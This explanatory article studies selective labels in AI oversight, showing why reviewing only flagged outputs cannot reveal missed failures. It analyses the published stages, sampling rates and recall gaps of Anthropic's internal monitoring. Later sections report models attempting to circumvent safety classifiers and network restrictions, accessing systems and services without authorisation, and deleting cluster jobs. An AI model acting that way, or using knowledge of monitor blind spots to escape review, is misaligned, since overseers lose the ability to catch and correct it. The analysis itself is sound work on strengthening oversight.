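# Selective Labels in AI Oversight: Measuring Failures Among Outputs That Were Never Flagged

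## What review of flagged outputs can and cannot measure

Companies that run AI systems at scale cannot have people read every output, so they commonly use an automated flagger to select the small share that reviewers will read. The flagger may be a classifier, a second model or a simple rule. The reviewers' verdicts determine what happens to each flagged output, and operators also use the accumulated verdicts to judge how well the oversight works.

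The record contains human verdicts only on outputs that the flagger selected. Researchers call this a problem of *selective labels*, meaning that labels exist only for cases selected by an earlier decision, in this case the decision to flag. An output is a *failure* if a careful human reviewer would judge that it breaks the standard in force, whether that standard forbids weapons instructions or requires an accurate summary. A *miss* is a failure that the flagger did not flag. Misses get no human label, so nobody can count them from the record.

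### The path of an output

The operator's software logs each output from the AI system, and the flagger scores the output by its estimated likelihood of being a failure. Outputs that score above a threshold join a queue, where a person reads each one and records a verdict. The rest stay in storage, unread, until the operator deletes them.

Large providers describe such arrangements in their own documents. Google keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days, according to *Abuse monitoring*, its policy page for Gemini developers. When its filters flag something, authorised employees may review the content and confirm or correct the classification. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts, responses and classifier results, for up to 30 days by default. At Microsoft, a language model may check a sample of the flagged material before any human review, and people see only some of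 the cases.

In research on monitoring, human reviewers often see mainly flagged outputs. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) studies monitors that raise alarms about AI agents. It assumes a fixed budget of human inspections, all used to find false alarms among the alarms raised. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a working detector of attacks on language models. Its reviewers get a sample of both detections and near-misses, weighted toward those that look risky, new or costly to customers.

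*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this arrangement. At each round *t*, an AI system proposes a decision with a confidence score. Let *e*ₜ equal 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *H*ₜ equal 1 if an expert audits the decision and 0 if not. The operator learns *e*ₜ only when *H*ₜ = 1. A wrong decision gets through when *e*ₜ(1 − *H*ₜ) = 1, which can happen only in rounds where the operator does not learn *e*ₜ.

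### Four cells, two of them empty

Sorting outputs by whether the flagger flagged them, and by whether they are failures, gives a table with four cells.

| | Failure | Not a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | *A*: caught failures | *B*: false alarms | *A* + *B* |
| **Unflagged** | *C*: misses | *D*: sound outputs, passed | *C* + *D* |

Four rates come out of these cells:

- *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are failures, *A* / (*A* + *B*).
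- *Recall* is the share of all failures that the flagger caught, *A* / (*A* + *C*).
- *Prevalence* is the share of all outputs that are failures, (*A* + *C*) / (*A* + *B* + *C* + *D*).
- The *residual failure rate* is the share of unflagged outputs that are failures, *C* / (*C* + *D*).

Human review fills *A* and *B*. Software can count outputs that nobody has read, so the operator also knows the total *C* + *D*, but how that total divides between misses and sound outputs remains unknown. Of the four rates, only precision makes do with the cells that review fills. The other three all need *C*. (The table takes the reviewers' verdicts as correct. Gibbs and colleagues assume the same of their auditor.)

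Take an invented operator whose system produces 1,000,000 outputs a week. The flagger flags 10,000 of them, people read all 10,000, and they confirm 2,000 as failures. The other 990,000 go unread. Precision is 2,000 / 10,000, or 20%. Recall depends on what is in the unread pile:

| Residual failure rate | Misses | Recall | Prevalence | Review record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.20% | 10,000 read, 2,000 failures |
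| 0.1% | 990 | 67% | 0.30% | 10,000 read, 2,000 failures |
| 1% | 9,900 | 17% | 1.19% | 10,000 read, 2,000 failures |

The last column is the same in every row. An operator with a perfect flagger would have the same records, including every individual verdict, as one whose flagger misses five of every six failures. Adding reviewers to the flagged queue would not help, since people already read all of it.

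If *r* is the residual failure rate, recall in this example is 2,000 / (2,000 + 990,000*r*). The record alone is consistent with any *r* from 0 to 1, and therefore with any recall from 100% down to 0.2%. Recall near the bottom of that range is implausible for a working product, but ruling it out requires evidence from outside the record. Even a small *r* lowers recall sharply, because there are 99 unflagged outputs for each flagged one. Recall falls to one half when about one unflagged output in 495 is a failure. A person could therefore review a few hundred unflagged outputs and find no failures, even though the flagger misses half of them overall.

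The residual failure rate is easily confused with one minus recall. Both count misses, but the first divides them by the number of unflagged outputs and the second by the number of failures. In the middle row of the table, the 990 misses make up 0.1% of the unflagged outputs and 33% of the failures. An operator could truthfully report that 99.9% of unflagged outputs are fine while a third of all failures go unflagged. Gibbs and colleagues set out to control the expected number of unaudited errors divided by the expected number of errors, which is essentially one minus recall.

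### What the reviewed cells do support

Precision shows an operator how much reviewer time goes to false alarms. In the example it is exact, because people read every flagged output. A random sample of the flagged outputs would also give a fair estimate. The estimate becomes unreliable when other information about the outputs also affects which ones people read. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* reports that the predictive values of medical tests (precision is the positive one) stay unbiased if the test result alone determines which patients get the definitive check, but not if doctors also use other information about the patient. The same problem arises when a queue puts the riskiest-looking flags first, or when a language model filters the flags before people see them. The share of failures among the outputs people read then depends on the whole selection process, and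 it may be well above the flagger's own precision.

Reviewing flagged outputs also gives a close estimate of the false-alarm rate among sound outputs, *B* / (*B* + *D*), even though *D* is unknown. In the example, the rate is 0.80% if there are no misses and 0.81% if there are 9,900. It barely changes because sound outputs are so numerous. A few thousand misses have a much larger effect on recall because failures are scarce.

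High precision is not evidence of high recall. Suppose the operator raises the threshold until the flagger flags only 100 outputs a week, all of them blatant failures. Precision is now 100%. But if the system's outputs have not changed, the flagger now misses at least 1,900 failures a week that reviewers used to see, so recall is at most 5%.

Trends in the record are ambiguous for a similar reason. Confirmed failures as a share of all outputs equal recall times prevalence, which is 0.2% in each row of the example (100% of 0.20%, 67% of 0.30%, 17% of 1.19%). If the weekly count of confirmed failures drops from 2,000 to 1,000, the system may be failing half as often, or recall may have halved because users found a way of asking that the flagger does not detect. The operator would want to respond to these two cases in opposite ways but cannot tell them apart from the record.

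Recall cannot be computed from the review record alone, because the record contains only flagged outputs. The flagger flagged all 2,000 failures in the record, so the calculation gives a recall of 100%, as it would for any flagger that catches at least one failure.

### Bail, loans and biopsies

The term "selective labels" comes from work on bail. When a judge in the United States releases a defendant before trial, the court later finds out whether the defendant returns. When the judge detains the defendant, there is nothing to find out. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), wanted to know whether a predictive model could make these decisions better than judges do, and found that the outcomes they needed were themselves a product of the judges' choices. The defendants with known outcomes were the ones whom judges had thought fit to release, which is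 far from a random sample of everyone who came before the court. (Their own way round the difficulty, which they call contraction, exploits the differences between one judge and another.)

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits that paper with coining the term and calls the problem "ubiquitous". D'Amour, a researcher at Google DeepMind, first encountered it as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. Repayment data showed whether the model or the loan officers were right when the officers had approved someone the model would have refused, but there was no such data when the officers had refused someone the model would have approved, because no loan was made. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that work on this gap is known in credit scoring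 as "reject inference". It adds that an error rate measured on approved applicants describes only those applicants, and that researchers have found such rates misrepresent how credit models perform on everyone who applies.

The analogy with AI oversight holds in its main point but fails in two ways. First, a lender sees which of its loans went bad but not which rejected applicants would have repaid, so its excess caution stays hidden. When reviewers read only flagged outputs, they can see the false alarms, and excess leniency is hidden instead. Second, the missing labels in AI oversight can still be obtained. Nobody can find out what a detained defendant would have done on release, but an unflagged output lacks a label only because nobody has read it, and someone still can for as long as the operator keeps it in the log.

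Medical researchers had described the same fault decades earlier under the name *verification bias*. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) trace the idea to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes and illustrate it with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. The definitive check is a biopsy, which doctors recommend only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml. Doctors therefore learn little about how many men below the threshold have cancer.

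Cronin and Vickers also give a hypothetical case in which an imaging test screens 500 patients for cancer and finds something abnormal in 100 of them. Of those 100, 75 have a biopsy and 50 prove to have the disease. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 prove to have the disease. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity (medicine's word for recall) of 91%. But three quarters of the abnormal group had a biopsy, compared with only a tenth of the normal group. Scaling the biopsy results up to the full size of each group gives about 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 normal ones. Sensitivity then falls to 67 out of 117, or 57%, while specificity, the share of healthy patients who have normal scans, rises from 58% to 91%.

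*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* states as a general rule that sensitivity comes out too high and specificity too low when only patients with positive results get the definitive check. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had verification bias that the investigators had not recognised. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

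The correction in the imaging example depends entirely on the 40 patients who had a biopsy after a normal scan. Without them there would be no rate to scale up, and the number of cancers among the 400 could be anything from 0 to 400. The operator with 990,000 unread outputs likewise has no rate from which to estimate the number of failures among them.

### Positivity and ignorability

Statisticians use two conditions to judge whether a partly labelled record can stand in for a complete one. Both concern an output's *inclusion probability*, the chance that a person reads and labels it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) discusses the two conditions for the case where a decision-maker's prediction determines which labels exist.

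*Positivity* requires every kind of output to have an inclusion probability above zero, where outputs are of the same kind if their recorded features (score, length, language and so on) are the same. The imaging example satisfies it, since patients with normal scans had about a one in ten chance of a biopsy. Bail decisions can violate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that defendants arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges detain all of them, court records will never contain the outcome of releasing one. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider positivity rarely reasonable under selective labels, because the cases that a decision-maker finds easiest to screen out never get a label. A model's predictions for such cases are extrapolations and may be wrong.

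*Ignorability* requires that, among outputs with the same recorded features, whether an output is reviewed is unrelated to whether it is a failure. This holds by design in Cronin and Vickers's simulation of 5,000 patients. A patient's chance of getting the definitive check rose with the test result and depended on nothing else, so sick and healthy patients with the same result were equally likely to get it. Loan officers break the condition because, as D'Amour observes, people who make decisions draw on "intangibles" that never enter the data. Of two applicants with identical files, an officer may approve the one who seemed more dependable in person. If that impression helps predict repayment, the repayment rate among approved applicants will overstate how often refused applicants with the same files would have repaid.

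Flagged-only review satisfies ignorability, but that doesn't help. When a threshold on a logged score decides everything, people read either all the outputs with a given score or none of them, so within a score there is no variation in review that could be related to failure. But positivity fails for 99% of the outputs in the example, and no weighting of the reviewed ones can make up for that. Even a complete log, with every feature the flagger used, doesn't remove the problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe the same about human decisions, where standard corrections can fail even when the data contain everything the decision-maker knew.

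Reading near-misses, as in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, gives borderline outputs some chance of a label, but gives none to outputs that the flagger scored as plainly harmless. If the flagger has a blind spot, the failures it misses will be among those outputs. The algorithms of Gibbs and colleagues avoid this gap by sending an auditor every low-confidence decision and, with a small "spot-check" probability, each of the remaining decisions, so every decision has some chance of being audited.

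## Tracing where an output loses its chance of human review

In the invented operator's pipeline, the flagger scores every output and people read everything it flags. Pipelines in use tend to lose outputs at more stages, because some traffic never reaches the monitor, low-compute classifiers discard some flags before anyone sees them, and reviewers read only part of what remains. To learn which outputs a person could ever read, an operator has to record, at each stage, an output's chance of reaching the next.

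### The stages and their rates

For most pipelines the list looks something like this:

1. Logging: the operator's software stores the output.
2. Coverage: the output comes from a product, team or tool that the monitoring system watches.
3. Sampling: the system selects the output for the automated monitor, if the monitor does not check everything.
4. Flagging: the monitor flags it.
5. Filtering: later classifiers, rules or summarisers keep the flag instead of dismissing it as a false alarm.
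6. Reading: a person opens the output.

An output's inclusion probability is the product of its chances of passing each of these six stages, given that it passed the earlier ones. For a failure to count as found, it must also pass a seventh stage, in which the reader recognises it as a failure.

Software carries out the first five stages, so the operator can count what enters and leaves each one. The number leaving one stage should match the number entering the next. If the monitor raises 10,000 flags in a week and the filter receives 9,400, then 600 flags went somewhere not on the list of stages. Logging comes first because a gap there hides every later gap. At the AI developer Anthropic, a setting that turned off classifiers on contractors' traffic also turned off flag logging, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of a company document.

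The losses multiply. Take 1,000 failures and a pipeline with invented rates, in which the monitor checks everything within coverage and people read everything the filter keeps:

| Stage | Share of arriving failures that pass | Failures left | Failures lost here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| Flagged | 90% | 810 | 90 |
| Kept by the filter | 80% | 648 | 162 |
| Recognised by the reader | 90% | 583 | 65 |

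No single rate looks alarming, but the pipeline finds only 58% of the failures. An operator who tested the flagger alone would report a recall of 90%. The table also shows that improving the filter could help more than perfecting the flagger. A perfect flagger would raise the number of failures found from 583 to 648, while a filter that kept 95% of failures instead of 80% would raise it to 693. If reviewers had time to read only a random tenth of what the filter kept, they would find about 58 of the 1,000 failures.

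### Rates among outputs and rates among failures

The percentages in that table are shares of failures, which may be quite different from the shares of outputs that an operator can calculate from log counts. Suppose monitoring covers 90% of outputs, but failures are ten times as common in the other 10%, perhaps because people try out new tools there. Then monitoring covers only 47% of failures (0.9 out of 0.9 + 1.0), and the pipeline as a whole finds 31%.

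Each rate also has to be measured on the failures that reach that stage. Suppose a flagger catches half of all failures and a filter, tested separately, keeps half. If both pass the same half, the pipeline finds 50% of failures. If they err independently, it finds 25%, and if the filter discards the failures that the flagger catches, it finds none. An operator can't distinguish these cases by testing the stages separately, but can measure the combined rate by putting known failures in at the start of the pipeline and counting how many come out at the end.

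To get known failures, the operator can write them and plant them in the traffic, or use real ones that came to light some other way, such as through a user's complaint. Results from planted failures depend on how closely they resemble real ones. With real failures, the operator looks up the stage at which each one stopped on its way to human review. Real failures are better evidence of which stages lose failures, but poor evidence of how many are lost, since they include only the ones somebody noticed.

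### Random losses and losses by rule

A stage can discard outputs in two ways, and which way it uses matters more than how many outputs it discards. An operator that can run its monitor on only 5% of traffic may pick that 5% at random. Every output then has a known 1 in 20 chance of selection, so each failure found in the sample represents about 20 in the traffic. The estimate of total failures will be noisy if failures are rare, but it will be right on average.

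Unlike a random stage, a score threshold passes every output above it and none below it. An operator can still estimate the total number of failures after a random stage drops 95% of them, but can't estimate how many a threshold dropped, even if it was only 5%. An output's chance of reaching human review is the product of its chances at each stage, so random sampling before a threshold doesn't help the outputs below it, whose chance is still zero.

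Two other common rules behave like thresholds. Coverage rules exclude a product or team outright, whatever its outputs contain. A ranked queue, in which reviewers read the 50 most worrying items each week, has a cut-off that depends on the other items in the queue, so reviewers might read an output in a quiet week but not the same output in a busy one. Nobody can state the output's inclusion probability without knowing what else arrived.

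Operators sometimes describe a random sample of unflagged outputs that only a second model reads in full. This doesn't satisfy positivity for human labels, which requires every output to have a chance of being read by a person. Suppose the invented operator randomly samples 10,000 of its 990,000 unflagged outputs. The second model flags 50 of them, and people read those 50 and confirm 20 failures. Each sampled output represents 99, so the second model would flag about 4,950 of all the unflagged outputs, of which about 1,980 would be failures.

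Adding the estimated 1,980 misses to the 2,000 failures already caught puts the first flagger's recall at about 50% at best, allowing for sampling error. But the other 9,950 sampled outputs still have no human label. Any kind of failure that the second model scores as harmless still has zero probability of human review, so the 1,980 figure covers only misses that this model can recognise. The "spot-check" of Gibbs and colleagues avoids this problem because an expert reviews the randomly chosen decisions.

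### Anthropic's pipeline in February 2026

Anthropic publishes enough about how it monitors its staff's use of Claude models for an outsider to try to trace where an output loses its chance of human review. The monitoring checks transcripts after the event for misaligned actions, such as a model tampering with safety research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a version built around Claude Code, the tool employees use to have a model edit code and run commands.

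For more than 90% of employees, a supervising model ran on at least 10% of code edits and commands. It covered a larger share of actions because it also examined the other actions in the same task. It produced about 10,000 positives a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm, and a summarising tool condensed the remaining transcripts. A researcher then reviewed the summaries and about 20 transcripts a week.

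Twenty transcripts against 10,000 positives is one in 500. This ratio is rough because one transcript may produce several positives, and the researcher also knew of other transcripts through their summaries. But for nearly everything the supervisor flagged, a person saw at most a model's account of what had happened. A researcher who reads 20 filtered transcripts does not even know the supervisor's precision, whereas the operator in the invented example knows its flagger's precision exactly.

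Anthropic tested the supervisor but not the filter. The supervisor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attack transcripts, 98% of 46 from outside researchers, and all 37 from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. These rates measure only the flagging stage, on constructed cases. Anthropic also reported that neither the supervisors nor its employees had found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to the dangers in question. Because the filter's losses are unknown, that finding is little evidence about actions that neither the supervisors nor employees noticed.

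### The version of April 2026

Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that employees were using for tasks lasting hours or days. The update described a larger pipeline, now with two monitors. One reads only *completions*, the model's individual responses, along with the reasoning it writes before answering ("extended thinking"). The other also reads the prompt. How much traffic each monitor checks depends on the type of traffic, particularly whether it comes from a common *agent scaffold*, the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps.

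| Traffic from most internal users | Monitor | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking, most common agent scaffolds | Completion only | All |
| Completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% |
| Exchanges in which the model acts through a tool, most common scaffolds | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other internal programming-interface traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
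| All traffic | Prompt and completion | A further 0.02% |
| Anything the completion-only monitor flags | Prompt and completion | All |

These rates apply to single exchanges, and a long task contains many of them. If the system samples each exchange independently at 25%, the monitor has a 94% chance of checking at least one exchange in a task with ten eligible exchanges. Anthropic accordingly says that the 25% rate covers most prompts from the common scaffolds. At 0.2%, the chance is 2% for ten exchanges and 18% for a hundred.

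If the subsampling is random, this part of the loss is recoverable, and a failure found at the 0.2% rate represents about 500 like it. But the samples go to a monitor, and only those it flags can go further. The current prompt-and-completion monitor flags about 1% of the internal traffic it checks, and a second stage removes 95% of the flags. At those rates, 100,000 checked exchanges yield about 1,000 flags, of which 50 remain after the second stage. A summarising tool picks out the most concerning, and researchers read about 50 *trajectories* (complete records of a task) a week. For the prompt-and-completion monitor, about 30 summaries a week reach a researcher, according to the update.

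The pipeline Anthropic describes includes no step for people to read exchanges that neither monitor flagged. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) or most evaluations. Training has a separate monitor, but Anthropic warns that it might not reliably catch dangerous incidents if they were rare. Anthropic logs all reinforcement-learning trajectories and most evaluation trajectories, so people could still read those later.

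### What Anthropic knows about its misses

Anthropic tested the second stage once, by inserting into a day's traffic five transcripts from an internal exercise in which people staged misbehaviour. The second stage surfaced four of them, for an estimated recall of 80%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 28% to 99%. Even that interval assumes that the five transcripts are typical of the failures the company cares about. Anthropic also says that it regularly changes the second-stage filters without measuring the effect on recall, so the result may come from a filter it has since replaced. It did not run a similar test on the second stage that handles the completion-only monitor's flags.

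The cause is clearer from two real misses. In both, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged exchanges from both incidents, but the second stage surfaced neither. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage concentrates on the most dangerous pathways, although it considers the deletions clear violations of what users intended and would have liked to see them surfaced. The two stages in effect applied different standards. Human reviewers therefore see only failures that meet both, and an operator who measured the monitor's recall against the broader standard would not notice the omissions.

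The best evidence on the monitor itself comes from seven real transcripts that showed reckless behaviour or a security risk, many of which were found independently of the pipeline. An early version of the prompt-and-completion monitor flagged six of them and its replacement flagged five, even though the replacement did better on synthetic transcripts (100% against 92%). Seven cases are too few to show which version is better, and five out of seven is compatible with a recall anywhere from 29% to 96%. Still, the disagreement between the real and synthetic results is a reason not to assume that a monitor will catch the same share of real cases as synthetic ones.

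Set against the stages, the April figures look like this:

| Stage | Rate among outputs | Evidence on the rate among real failures |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Most internal users; no reinforcement learning, few evaluations | None |
| Sampling | From 0.02% to all, by type of traffic | The sampling rate itself, if the draw is random |
| Flagging | About 1% of checked exchanges | 5 of 7 real transcripts |
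| Filtering | 5% of flags | 4 of 5 staged transcripts; 2 real incidents lost |
| Reading | About 50 trajectories a week | None |
| Recognition | No figure | None |

These facts support the claim that the pipeline can find serious misbehaviour. Anthropic says it surfaced several of the most important dangerous actions during the model's deployment, and some instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. The update does not include the share of all real failures that reach a researcher, or the failure rate among exchanges that the monitors passed. Multiplying the values in the last column would not produce either figure, because half of the column is empty and the rest comes from a dozen cases.

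Anthropic likens gaps in deployment coverage to "a fixed reduction in classifier recall", which amounts to adding one more factor to the product. This is fair if failures are about as common outside coverage as inside it. If they are more common outside, the reduction is larger than we would estimate from the uncovered share of traffic.

The company also argues that an unknown recall may matter less than it seems, because a model inclined to sabotage would probably try more than once, and monitoring needs to catch only one attempt to reveal the problem. The invented pipeline from earlier, which finds 58% of failures, would have a 99% chance of catching at least one of five attempts if each had an independent 58% chance of being caught.

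The chance of finding at least one of several failures depends mostly on whether the pipeline finds them independently. Suppose it finds 58% of failures because it always finds some kinds and never finds others. Then five failures of the same kind are no easier to find than one, and the chance of finding at least one stays at 58%. Random sampling gives each repeated failure another chance of being selected, but a filter that dismisses one failure will tend to dismiss similar ones. Both deletions stopped at the same stage, and Anthropic suspects the same cause for both.

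### Figures since April

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that monitoring of the internal use of a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had caught occasional attempts to circumvent safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. These appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This detection rate equals prevalence times recall, and recall is unknown. The true share could be as high as 0.017% if monitoring caught 58% of such attempts, or as high as 0.2% if it caught 5%.

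According to the account on rud.is, the company's August risk report left the sampling rates much the same. A newer model ran the prompt-and-completion monitor, which at some point processed roughly half of the text from agent scaffolds, and researchers still read about 50 trajectories a week. The report also describes another deletion of cluster jobs. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task, and one of its sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this. The harm resembles that of the two earlier deletions, which reached the filter but went no further. This deletion never entered the pipeline, so improving the monitor or the filter would not have brought it to a human reviewer.

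At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that offline monitoring now covered most other forms of internal agent use. The April table may therefore understate current coverage, but the post gives no new sampling rates. The post also has some evidence on the recognition stage. In the review of training environments, people had sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' flags as false alarms when the environments were in fact flawed, so those environments stayed in training longer.

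The same post concedes that the earlier work on monitoring had missed evaluations. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally it only ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. During cybersecurity evaluations built by an outside partner, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems because a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, observed in a letter to the company that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that the company began reviewing its evaluation transcripts only after OpenAI publicly disclosed a similar failure.

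That review also had a coverage gap. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, staff found more transcripts in which a model had internet access. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which the first search could not have found because it did not include those transcripts.

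Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a second reading. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, mainly because the wider search left so little out. But the first stage excluded 98% of the transcripts by rule, and a model did the second reading. Finding the four incidents again is a weak test of recall, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it broadened the search. In a separate check, its newer offline monitors would have missed the incident that worried the company most, though they caught the others.

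## Why reweighting cannot recover missed failures

*Inverse probability weighting* is a standard statistical correction for records in which some cases were more likely to be labeled than others. It counts each reviewed case as one divided by its inclusion probability, so a case with a one in ten chance of review stands for ten cases. Cronin and Vickers's imaging example effectively used this method to scale 5 cancers up to 50. However, no choice of weights lets an operator estimate its misses from the flagged outputs.

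### How the weights work

Let *y*ᵢ equal 1 if output *i* is a failure and 0 if not. Let *L*ᵢ equal 1 if a person reads and labels the output and 0 if not, and let πᵢ be its inclusion probability. The weighted estimate of the number of failures is the sum of *y*ᵢ/πᵢ over the outputs that people read. Two lines give its average over repeated draws:

- If πᵢ is above zero, *L*ᵢ equals 1 with probability πᵢ, so output *i* adds πᵢ × (*y*ᵢ/πᵢ) = *y*ᵢ on average.
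- If πᵢ is zero, nobody ever reads output *i*, so it adds 0 whether or not it is a failure.

When every output has a probability of review above zero, these contributions sum to the true number of failures. If some outputs have no chance of review, the sum omits any failures among them, and the estimate is too low by exactly the number omitted.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove a general version of this result for systems, such as recommenders, that log results only for the actions they take. They call the actions a system never takes "blind spots" and show that the weighted estimate is too low by the expected reward of those actions. In AI oversight, the action is having a person read the output and the reward is finding a failure, so the error consists entirely of missed failures.

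In the shared example, people read all 10,000 flagged outputs. Each has an inclusion probability of 1 and therefore a weight of 1, so the estimate stays at 2,000 failures. If people had instead read a random fifth of the flagged outputs, they would have found about 400 failures among 2,000 outputs, and weights of 5 would have brought the estimate back to about 2,000, give or take 160. The weights account for flagged failures that nobody read, but not for unflagged failures, because the reviewed outputs represent only flagged ones.

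The weights do at least show how many outputs the reweighted sample cannot represent. They should add up to roughly the number of outputs in the population, but here they add up to 10,000 under either reading plan, which is 990,000 short.

The same error distorts comparisons between flaggers. Suppose a replacement would flag 6,000 of the same outputs, including 1,500 of the confirmed failures, plus 4,000 outputs that the current flagger passes. On the weighted record, it would catch 1,500 failures and the current flagger 2,000, even if all 4,000 new flags were failures. No replacement can score above 2,000, because the record contains no other failures. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that choosing a policy this way can go badly wrong even with unlimited data. In their example, where rewards run from −1 to 0, the procedure may select a policy with an average reward of −0.7 over one with −0.1.

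A fixed threshold is the extreme case because chance plays no part in which outputs are flagged. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) addresses this problem for recommenders that follow fixed rules by using the randomness in users' clicks. There is no comparable randomness when people read every flagged output and no others.

### Zero by rule and zero by chance

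A kind of output may be missing from the reviewed cases because it could never have been reviewed, or by chance. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) show in *Positivity* that data alone cannot distinguish the two. In their example, all 15 people of a certain kind in a sample took a treatment. People of that kind may always take it, or 1% of them may not, and the sample happened to include none of those. A larger sample would help only in the second case. Under flagged-only review, the operator knows that the first case applies, because they set the threshold that excludes unflagged outputs from review.

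Software can hide this difficulty, however, when an operator estimates inclusion probabilities from the data instead of taking them from the rule. Logistic regression, a common choice, never returns a probability of exactly zero, so every output appears to have had some chance of review. Zivich and colleagues also tried a random forest, a more flexible method, on their example. When each final group had to contain at least ten observations, the forest gave probabilities close to the logistic ones. When the minimum was five, it could return a zero, which made the weighted estimate impossible to compute. The data had the same gap under both settings, but only the lower minimum could reveal it.

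### Two worlds with the same record

Replacing weighting with another estimator would not help, because no estimator can recover the number of missed failures from the operator's log. In the shared example, the log is the same whether there are no missed failures or 9,900.

An estimator is a rule for turning data into a number, so it gives the same number in both worlds. An estimate of 0 misses is wrong by 9,900 in the second world, an estimate of 9,900 is wrong by the same amount in the first, and an estimate of 4,950 is wrong by 4,950 in both. Waiting does not help. After a year the operator has 520,000 verdicts, and the two records are still identical, even though the number of misses is 0 in one world and 514,800 in the other.

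Economists call this an *identification* problem. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes it from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows. An identification problem would remain even with an infinite sample of the same kind of data, and only a better kind can reduce it.

The operator also has the text of the unflagged outputs, but it is the same in both worlds, so it can't show which one is real. The worlds differ in how a careful reviewer would judge that text, and the record contains such judgements only for flagged outputs. A program can read the unflagged text and judge it, but using its judgements requires assuming that they match a reviewer's on a kind of output that no reviewer has labelled.

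There are many more than two such worlds. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that if outcomes are yes-or-no and there is no restriction on how cases came to be labelled, an analyst can assign any failure rate to the unlabelled cases of each kind and still reproduce the observed data exactly.

### Why ignorability does not help

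Ignorability means that, among outputs of the same kind, whether an output is reviewed is unrelated to whether it is a failure. Under this assumption, the operator can use the failure rate among reviewed outputs of a given kind to estimate the rate among unreviewed ones. Reviewing only flagged outputs satisfies ignorability, but it violates positivity, the assumption that every kind of output has some chance of being reviewed. Nothing below the flagging threshold is reviewed, so the failure rate among reviewed outputs there is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) therefore assumes both ignorability and positivity before estimating how well a lending model performs on all applicants.

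An operator could restore positivity by ignoring the score and treating all 1,000,000 outputs as one kind. Each output then has a 1% inclusion probability and a weight of 100, which gives an estimate of 200,000 failures. But ignorability fails badly, because the flagger selected the 10,000 outputs for looking like failures. Ignorability requires taking the score into account, which violates positivity.

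The two conditions can hold or fail in any combination:

| Review rule | Positivity | Ignorability | Average result of weighting by recorded features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery in which the recorded score sets each output's chance, never zero | Holds | Holds | All failures |
| People read everything above a score threshold | Fails | Holds | Failures above the threshold only |
| People read outputs of every kind, but mainly those that drew complaints nobody recorded | Holds | Fails | A wrong total |
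| Judges detain everyone charged with certain crimes, and use unrecorded impressions in other cases | Fails | Fails | A wrong total for part of the population |

As an example of the third row, suppose 1,000 outputs have the same recorded features. People read the 100 that drew complaints and find 40 failures. Giving each of these 100 outputs a weight of 10 produces an estimate of 400 failures. If only 18 of the other 900 outputs are failures, the true number is 58. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem in models that predict acute heart disease from an electrocardiogram. Doctors decide whom to send for definitive testing partly on evidence that the electrocardiogram doesn't show. The model therefore learns the risk among tested patients with a given electrocardiogram, which may differ from the risk among untested patients with the same electrocardiogram.

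Better logging would help in the third row, because an operator that recorded the complaints could adjust for them. In bail, a fuller record of what judges saw might restore ignorability but not positivity. Logging can't help in the second row, where the operator has to change who reads which outputs.

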